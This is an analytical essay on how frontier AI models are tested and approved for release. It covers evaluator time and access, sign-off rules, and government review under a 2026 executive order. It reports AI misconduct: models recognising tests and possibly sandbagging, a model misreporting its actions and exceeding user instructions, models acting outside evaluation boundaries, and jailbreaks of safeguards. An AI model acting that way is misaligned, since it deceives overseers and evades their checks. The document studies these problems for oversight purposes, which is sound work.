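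| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 |

All of the windows are shorter than 20 working days, although the first four models came out before the EU published its code in July 2025. The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report, and they match if OpenAI counted only working days.

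The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern inside the British government and the institute. The zero refers only to testing by UK AISI, and Anthropic may have used other outside testers.

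A short testing window can prevent an external evaluator from formally assessing a model. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Declining was probably more useful than issuing a thin report, which reviewers could easily have mistaken for a clean result.

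The table is not a representative sample of the industry. For many models, nobody disclosed how long outside testing lasted, and it's hard to guess which way this biases the figures. Developers have an incentive to publicise long testing periods, but evaluators who had very little time also have a reason to say so, because it explains the limits of their results. Evaluators can also have access for longer than they spend testing. METR, for example, received GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three. And the table leaves out the developers' own testing, which may have started much earlier.

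### Reports of compressed testing at OpenAI

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. Outside testers had about two and a half months with a series of unfinished versions of GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. Press accounts that year described the safety testing of GPT-4o as compressed. They could be accurate even though outside testing began in March, because testers can have months with early versions and very little time with one close to the final model.

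In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had again cut the time for testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the reports said that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

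Heidecke's reply is convincing for some of the testing. If a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, spending two weeks on it by hand adds nothing. But automation helps less with inventing a test for a new ability, and the correction to METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 came from human review. OpenAI could check whether faster testing misses anything by running the old and new processes on the same model and comparing the results.

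The documented testing windows have not steadily shortened. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then about three weeks with o3 and three with GPT-5. But METR noted that it did its o3 work in "only three weeks", so even its longest windows in the table were apparently tight.

### Testing one version and releasing another

METR had a week with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that, according to OpenAI, differed slightly from the released model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences, which is sensible, but the results arrive too late to inform the release decision.

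Longer testing windows can worsen the mismatch between the model tested and the model released. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing while it continues to train the model may end up with a thorough report on a version it never releases.

When testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards, the developer changes the safeguards, and the test results no longer describe the current system. After UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates. UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

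Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. OpenAI had also run red-teaming campaigns with outside testers, and the final safeguards blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. But blocking known attacks is much easier than resisting new ones, and another six hours of expert work might have produced another jailbreak. Transformer was right that a retest by UK AISI would have been much stronger evidence than the company's assurance, though it acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust.

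OpenAI later reported testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds and against new automated attacks run with its latest internal tools. This goes further than retesting known weaknesses, but OpenAI is still testing its own safeguards with its own tools, which may miss the same weaknesses that OpenAI does.

Model versions can also get mixed up in the paperwork. The AI self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 system card begins by ruling out High capability for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, although the card gives a conclusion for GPT-5.5 elsewhere. Reviewers should ask which version produced each result and what has changed since.

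### Limited access and tests that are too easy

Charnock and colleagues divide testers' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal signals and fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and change all of its internal workings.

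Deeper access to a model can partly make up for limited testing time. If testers can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, they don't need to sample thousands of answers to estimate how often it would give a particular one. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities hidden by the model's training to refuse. Attacks on a model's internal workings have also uncovered dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning missed.

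The testing of GPT-5.5 shows how evaluators' access affects the evidence they can gather. SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's external filters for biological content turned off, but the model still refused so often that SecureBio could analyse one of its tests only to a limited extent. Even with another month on the same checkpoints, SecureBio could have run into the same refusals. UK AISI and CAISI received a checkpoint trained to refuse less.

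Developers have real reasons to limit access. Evaluators with enough information could reconstruct parts of a model's design, and a leaked report on weak safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and other precautions common in other industries.

The tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI attributed these incidents to a combination of the test setups, their controls and the models' growing abilities. In some cybersecurity evaluations, testers lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. These evaluations need strong containment, which takes time to build and check.

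Even with full access, reviewers learn little from a test that every new model passes. OpenAI didn't run its professional-level hacking challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version, because the standard model had already reached the ceiling. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, found that GPT-5.5 could solve all of its individual-skill challenges. These results show that the model has at least a certain level of skill, but not how close it is to the Critical threshold.

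Irregular's harder tests were more informative. GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 26%, compared with five scenarios and 9% for GPT-5.4. Because GPT-5.5 has not mastered these scenarios, they can still measure improvement in the next model. OpenAI's most demanding test required working attacks on real, well-protected software. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but never produced a complete attack by itself, which OpenAI took as evidence against Critical capability.

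Very low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on a test of identifying which protein designs would bind to a target, below the 50% threshold OpenAI had set for concern. This is reassuring if the test showed the model's full ability, but poor instructions or unsuitable tools could also produce a score near zero.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to appear less capable, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in GPT-5.5's written reasoning in 22.1% of samples. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%.

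Apollo also tested directly for sandbagging by giving GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, for instance by leading it to believe that a high score might cause its developers to remove the ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, and sometimes it called the exercise a sandbagging test. Its honest answers in those samples are weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

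In 48% of samples, GPT-5.5 showed no sign of suspecting a test. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, it would have answered about 99.2% of them correctly. So it apparently didn't sandbag when it seemed unaware of the test, unless it noticed the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't say so. Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic acknowledged that this finding makes the apparent improvement hard to interpret. thezvi expects later Claude models to recognise tests better and mention it less, though he agrees that the problem isn't yet distorting the results much. If he is right, counting how often a model voices suspicion will become less useful as the problem gets worse.

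More realistic tests can help. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of its staff's real coding sessions and had the model redo parts of them. The new model seemed slightly more misaligned (acting against its users' or developers' intentions) in most categories, but OpenAI found no severe cases. A situation drawn from real work should be harder to recognise as a test, although it can only cover the kinds of work that staff already do. Reviewers should therefore discount good behaviour in laboratory tests more than they discount demonstrated ability, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one. (An exploited shortcut in the scoring is the main exception.)

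### What more days would mend

Extra days help most when testers know what they want to do but have not had time to do it. They could make 30 attempts at a network attack instead of 10, read the records of apparent successes, repeat tests that failed for technical reasons, and check that a repaired safeguard now works. Reviewers of Claude Opus 4.6 never received an assessment from Apollo, but might have with more time.

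Extra testing time would not help if the testers have the wrong checkpoint or a model that refuses their questions. It also does little about a test that is too easy unless someone uses the time to write a harder one, which is usually better done before the model exists. If a model recognises tests, evaluators can use the time to build more realistic situations, but they may never be sure that the model doesn't recognise those too.

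The time between the results and the release matters as much as the length of the test. A developer that allows 20 days of testing but releases the model the next day leaves no time to act on the results. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before release. UK AISI's eight days of work on Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release, if those were calendar days. If testers find a serious problem that late, reviewers have to choose between rushing a fix and delaying a planned launch.

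Outside testers can have more time without delaying the release equally if they start before the model is finished. Suppose they spend 15 working days building and trying out their tests on an early checkpoint. The developer then freezes the version it intends to release, and the testers spend five days running everything on it. Five more days are set aside for repairs and a retest. The testers get 20 working days before anyone has to respond to their findings, but the earliest release is only ten working days after the freeze. Evaluators placed inside the company could start even sooner.

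This schedule depends on the model staying unchanged after the freeze. If the developer does change the model, it should at least repeat the automated tests on the new version. If the developer changes a safeguard because people got past it, those people should test the new safeguard before release.

Small changes on the light route don't need all this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and basic information may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while white-box access might suit a model with a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. Three working days could be ample for a small change if evaluators have already built the tests.

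## Deciding who signs and who can refuse

When the test results are in, a developer needs a rule for who can release a model over whose objection. The developer has to decide whom to ask, what effect each person's objection has, who can override it, and what to record. It also has to decide what to do if people haven't answered by the launch date.

### What an objection does

Some people can only tell the decision-maker that a model is unsafe (a voice), while others can stop the release (a veto). Many arrangements fall between the two, in that a more senior person can overrule an objection but must make some effort to do so.

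Overruling is not always bad. The reviewer from the earlier calculations objects to 70% of flawed models and 10% of safe ones, and if her objections are final, the company holds back all of these models. If the chief executive overrules 40% of her objections regardless of merit, the company holds back 42% of flawed models and 6% of safe ones. If the chief executive instead judges objections well, overruling only 20% of the sound ones and 80% of the mistaken ones, the company holds back 56% of flawed models and 2% of safe ones.

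This could easily be better than a veto for mild and reversible flaws, but it's a bad trade for a flaw that could kill thousands of people. The calculation is also too favourable to the chief executive, whose judgement is likely to be worst when a launch is most valuable.

What happens when no one acts matters as much as the decision-maker's title. If a committee is too busy to meet, a release that needs its approval stops, but a release goes ahead if the committee only has the power to intervene.

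### OpenAI's process, step by step

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework sets out who does what at OpenAI. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so some of these roles may change.

1. Staff put the results of the automated tests in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.
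2. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information.
3. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create.
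4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it, and OpenAI has separately stated that the committee can delay a release.

The advisory group is not very independent of the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The framework also instructs the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is a reasonable way to avoid pointless delay, but the framework has no matching instruction to err on the side of caution.

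Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", so its members can't block a launch by failing to finish their review. The fast track for urgent reviews is for cases where a severe risk develops suddenly. No rule covers the more ordinary case in which the group still has questions the day before a scheduled launch.

For models with High capability, the same OpenAI framework calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, although a single person can approve the model's release.

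The board committee is the only body in this process that can stop the chief executive. But neither of OpenAI's documents requires the committee to vote before a launch, so its members have to notice a problem and act in time. Under the framework, they get "visibility into processes" but no set notice period. They could use their power to delay much more easily if they received the advisory group's unedited recommendation at least five working days before every major launch.

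The committee has at least one member willing to criticise the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and was to serve on the committee. A day later he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. But he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

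Other employees can raise concerns but cannot veto a release, so their concerns help only if someone with more power listens. They can request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and report suspected breaches of the framework. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which staff worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing.

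Objecting can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back former employees' vested shares and promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork. Dropping it removes one penalty for people who leave, but those who stay still depend on managers for pay and promotion.

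### How other developers divide the decision

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to make sure the company follows its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, from 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had stayed below a capability threshold and whether to release it. The officer's duties included approving deployment decisions, so it seems either of them could refuse. The policy didn't specify what would happen if they disagreed.

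If the two decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. They had to be told about a release but had no formal veto over it, though their power over the board gives a chief executive some reason to listen to them. Compared with OpenAI's process, Anthropic's included a second person in the decision and relied on the board more as an informed observer.

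The other large developers name offices or groups more often than individuals. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a suitable governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds is generally released. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Its February 2026 version uses early signs of dangerous abilities to decide which models get a deeper assessment. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team decides whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

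All three arrangements could work well or badly, depending on who makes the decision. A governance body could consist of independent specialists or of the executives who set the launch date. An outsider needs to know which it is and who can overrule it.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much 12 companies commit to do in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how the company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

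Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the combined best practice scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. If so, the poor governance scores are harder to excuse than the others.

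The researchers say it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score among the 12 companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would check that people had followed the release process.

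These scores measure documents, so a company with a strict but unpublished process could score poorly, and one that ignores its excellent published process could score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of this study, and it draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their practices. Another group with a different benchmark might have given very different percentages, so the absolute scores mean less than the gaps between companies.

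A clear document can also describe a weak check, as OpenAI's does with its advisory group.

### The Bing test in India

A veto has little effect if the people who run the product can launch it without seeking approval. This appears to have happened to a joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI created, though parts of the story are still disputed.

Microsoft stated in 2023 that it and OpenAI had established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later deployment in products. On paper, OpenAI, which built the models, and Microsoft, which offered them to customers, shared this gate.

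On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't verify the exchange, but found it resembled the disturbing replies other people got in February 2023 from the new version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft confirmed that month that Sydney had been a precursor to the new Bing.

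Kokotajlo gave the New York Times a more serious account in June 2024. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

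Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it. This is a little hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the board changed its name or form in between.

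A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 supported much of Kokotajlo's account. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, it reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored".

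After the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, also points to a confirmation of the story that someone at Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 there without the board's approval. GPT-4's use is therefore much better established than in 2024, and Shaw's denial on that point was wrong. Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam Online describes it, is about which model Bing used. The claim that the board had not approved the test rests mainly on people connected with OpenAI and on the New Yorker's reporting. It remains unclear who at either company knew what beforehand.

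If the account is right, the board failed both to prevent the test and to use what it revealed. Complaints from early use had appeared on a public forum about three months before the new Bing embarrassed Microsoft around the world. Either these warnings didn't reach anyone who could stop the launch, or they didn't persuade them.

People may also have honestly disagreed about whether a test in one country counts as a release. A developer can avoid this by requiring sign-off before anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the product team calls the launch. It can also enforce the rule with software that blocks outside traffic to any model version without a recorded approval. Someone could still bypass the block, but not by forgetting to ask for approval, and the attempt would leave a trace.

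### Whether a board has ever stopped a release

None of the best-known holds of 2026 is clearly a case of a board or safety committee stopping a release that management wanted. Anthropic's chief executive announced its pause himself. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done. That cancellation doesn't show that a committee overruled management.

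This is weaker evidence than it might seem. A committee can object in private and persuade management to back down, and outsiders would then see an ordinary delay. A credible veto might also never be used, because nobody would bring the committee a model it was sure to reject. From outside, such a committee looks the same as one that approves everything.

The clearest example of a board acting against management came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. He returned within days, and the board was remade with new members. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but it suggests that a board's legal powers can be weaker in practice than on paper when staff, investors and customers side with the chief executive. Directors who consider delaying a launch today presumably have that outcome in mind.

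A developer could settle some of the uncertainty by publishing how often its committee has asked for changes, delayed a launch or refused one. It wouldn't have to identify the models or reveal dangerous details.

### Decision registers and release clocks

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose making companies publicly accountable for this. They argue that organisations lose control of AI by delegating decisions until nobody can refuse. They want each developer to name a person responsible for every consequential decision, and to record the decision before acting on it.

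The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened, so the record would show who had overridden a warning that proved right. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary naming the decision owner. The challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

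OpenAI already does part of this. It documents the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and for major releases it promises to publish its reasons for deploying. But the framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to disclose that leadership rejected the group's advice, which outsiders would most want to know.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set four conditions for a satisfactory public answer: a named person, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an honest admission that nobody has. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does poorly by this standard. It gives a date and assigns the final decision to an office, but it contains no count of challenged or changed decisions and no record of a tested stop. The 2025 revision also gave safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI preferred to attack and assess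 its safeguards continuously. That may be a better way to find weak safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a committee can stop a launch.

Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative measure. The number of stops is misleading because a high count could mean either vigilant reviewers or careless developers. Their preferred measure has a similar weakness, since staff could raise trivial objections and make trivial changes in response. They expect companies to game whatever numbers matter, so they want an outsider to keep the logs.

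The paper also recommends that developers publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents it fixed in advance. The paper treats a growing gap between the two as a warning sign, but it doesn't claim that a model is safe when the review takes less time than development.

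Suppose a developer takes 90 days to build a model and 60 days to check it. If it starts building the next model as soon as one is ready, it will be two-thirds of the way through before it has the findings on the previous model. Every new model therefore begins without the results it needs, even though checking is faster than building. Rosenbacke and colleagues call these unfinished checks review debt. They propose that developers state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step can begin.

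No developer has tried this proposal, and the paper says that theory doesn't establish that it would work. The authors support it largely with 50 older institutions, from football referees to product recalls, which they selected and classified themselves. They assert, without offering measurements, that having to sign their decisions doesn't slow surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

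Naming a decision owner could also backfire. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. A manager who fears being blamed for a disaster might hold back every doubtful model, or collect so many opinions that no one could hold her responsible. The paper proposes judging her on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, whatever the outcome. This would help, but people looking back at a catastrophe rarely set the outcome aside.

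Even so, the register seems worth trying. It requires little more than writing down what a careful company should already know. If the company can't say who was able to refuse, it has found an important gap before the launch.

### Choosing the signatures

Adding signatures is an easy way to make a release process look careful. At OpenAI, an advisory group, the leadership and a board committee each review a model, but all three rely heavily on the same two reports, so any gap in those reports affects all three reviews.

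Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the poll before a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. This works because each station watches a different system, and the engineer watching fuel pressure knows something the others don't. But the poll leaves out objections from people without a station, as the Challenger launch showed.

Before adding a signature, a developer should ask what the new signer will examine that nobody else has, and whether the person who wants the launch can fire her. A biologist who runs her own tests is a much stronger check than a vice-president who only reads the biologist's conclusion. OpenAI's advisory group can choose to ask outside experts for their opinions on the evidence it receives. Requiring it to do so for the most dangerous abilities would probably do more good than adding another layer of management.

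For a new frontier model, a short list might look like this:

| Who signs | What the signature vouches for | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | Testers completed the agreed tests on the version that customers will get | The release waits for the missing tests, and nobody can override this |
| One specialist for each severe hazard | The safeguards are adequate for that hazard | The release waits unless the board committee overrides in writing |
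| Head of operations | Monitoring works, and staff have practised withdrawing the model | The release waits for the repair or the rehearsal |
| Chief executive | The remaining risk is worth accepting | There is no release |

The list of signers deliberately omits the head of product. She should explain the consequences of a delay to the others, who may not know them, but her approval isn't evidence that the model is safe. The chief executive signs last and can refuse for any reason, but can't single-handedly overrule a specialist. That limit is the largest difference from OpenAI's process.

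Specialists with vetoes may object too often, because they get blamed if a dangerous model is released and lose little if a safe one is held back. Each veto should therefore cover only the specialist's own subject, and she should have to write down her reason for using it and what evidence would change her mind. The board committee can then see whether she wants a particular test or only general reassurance. The committee needs its own technical advice to judge this, because directors who rely on management to explain the objection will tend to agree with management.

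The deadline rules should be set before anyone knows which launch they will delay. The review period should start when the file is complete. If staff count back from the launch date instead, a late test result shortens the review. If a signer hasn't answered by the end of the period, the release should wait while the question goes to the committee, which then has a few days to decide. This prevents a signer from blocking a model by not responding, and a product team from getting a release through by waiting out the deadline.

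If the developer changes the model after sign-off, the affected signers should review it again. A repaired refusal filter might take one specialist an hour to review, while a new checkpoint would need every signer. Small updates on the light route shouldn't need any of these signers. For most of them, one named owner and passing tests are enough, and the specialists will read the important files more carefully if they aren't also signing forty trivial ones a month.

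## Adding governments and outside auditors

Everyone who signs off on a release under the arrangement above either works for the developer or sits on its board. Outside reviewers don't profit from the launch, so they can object more freely. Government reviewers may also know things about foreign hackers or weapons that no company knows, and governments can sometimes force the developer to act. But outside review delays the developer, gives more people access to its secrets, and brings political considerations into the decision.

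Outside reviewers help most when they bring their own evidence. In the earlier example, a fifth of hazards did not appear in the evidence, and three in-house reviewers missed 22.2% of all hazards. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same file lowers that to 20.6%. Suppose instead that the fourth reviewer is an outside tester who is no more careful than the others, but whose own tests reveal half of the hazards that the company's tests don't. The four reviewers then miss only 13.6%. Either addition raises false holds from 27.1% to 34.4%, so an outsider who only reads the developer's report causes as many false holds as one who tests the model, but catches far fewer additional hazards.

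### What government testers add and lack

CAISI, the testing centre in the American Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI announced that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings. Unlike the company's own staff, a tester who has seen intelligence on how foreign states attack computer networks could check whether a model would help with those particular attacks.

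CAISI is short of people and computers. It has far less of both than the large technology companies, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to supply computing power for government tests and to have its technical staff work beside the evaluators. That eases the shortage, but a tester who depends on a company's computers and explanations is less independent of that company.

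Politics can affect who does the testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, so a government must either manage their conflicts of interest or accept having fewer good testers.

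Outside testing also creates new opportunities for theft. Testers most need the version of a model with its safeguards removed, which is also the version a criminal would most like to steal. A developer should therefore expect outside testers to protect that version as carefully as the developer does.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing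 a model.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait considerably longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Under the rule for holds described earlier, if the chance of a serious flaw is 5% and government testers add 40 percentage points to the chance of catching it, a 14-day hold is worthwhile when the flaw would do more than 700 times as much damage as a day's delay. The threshold rises to 1,500 times for a 30-day hold and 4,500 times for a 90-day hold.

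Testers would presumably find more in 90 days than in 30. But to add as much per day, they would have to triple their contribution from 40 percentage points to 120, which is impossible. The case for a short review is weaker if the government tests the model while the developer is still finishing its own work, because the review then adds little delay.

The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. As written, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is unremarkable at hacking.

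The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of its contents, citing people who had attended briefings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Various officials would take part in the review, but no single office would be in charge.

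The framework leaves out open models, although nobody can undo their release. Testing could do the most good before publication, so it should not be skipped just because a government reasonably decides that it has no practical way to control a file already in circulation.

Secrecy makes sense for the test, since developers could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on who takes part, how long the review lasts and who decides. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even the companies that helped with the framework were essentially working from memory. It also found no process for telling the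 public about incidents that a model causes before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of voluntary

GPT-5.6 was the first model released under the new arrangement, before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give it only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

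OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company sent customer names to the government and received feedback on them. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that anyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began.

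It is unclear how much of that delay the government caused. OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the wider launch, so it might have waited almost as long anyway. It had also concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on browser software, GPT-5.6 found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but no complete working attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

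*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and a White House official who denied it, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official is right that the text of the order does not require permission. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the same administration had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, to take its best models offline. After that, OpenAI would have taken a risk by treating a White House request as optional.

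The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that the voluntary system is really a licensing system. This conclusion is more persuasive because the two organisations agree on little else. An acknowledged licence normally comes with criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Neither OpenAI nor the customers whose names the government reviewed had any of these for GPT-5.6.

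### The recall of Claude Fable 5

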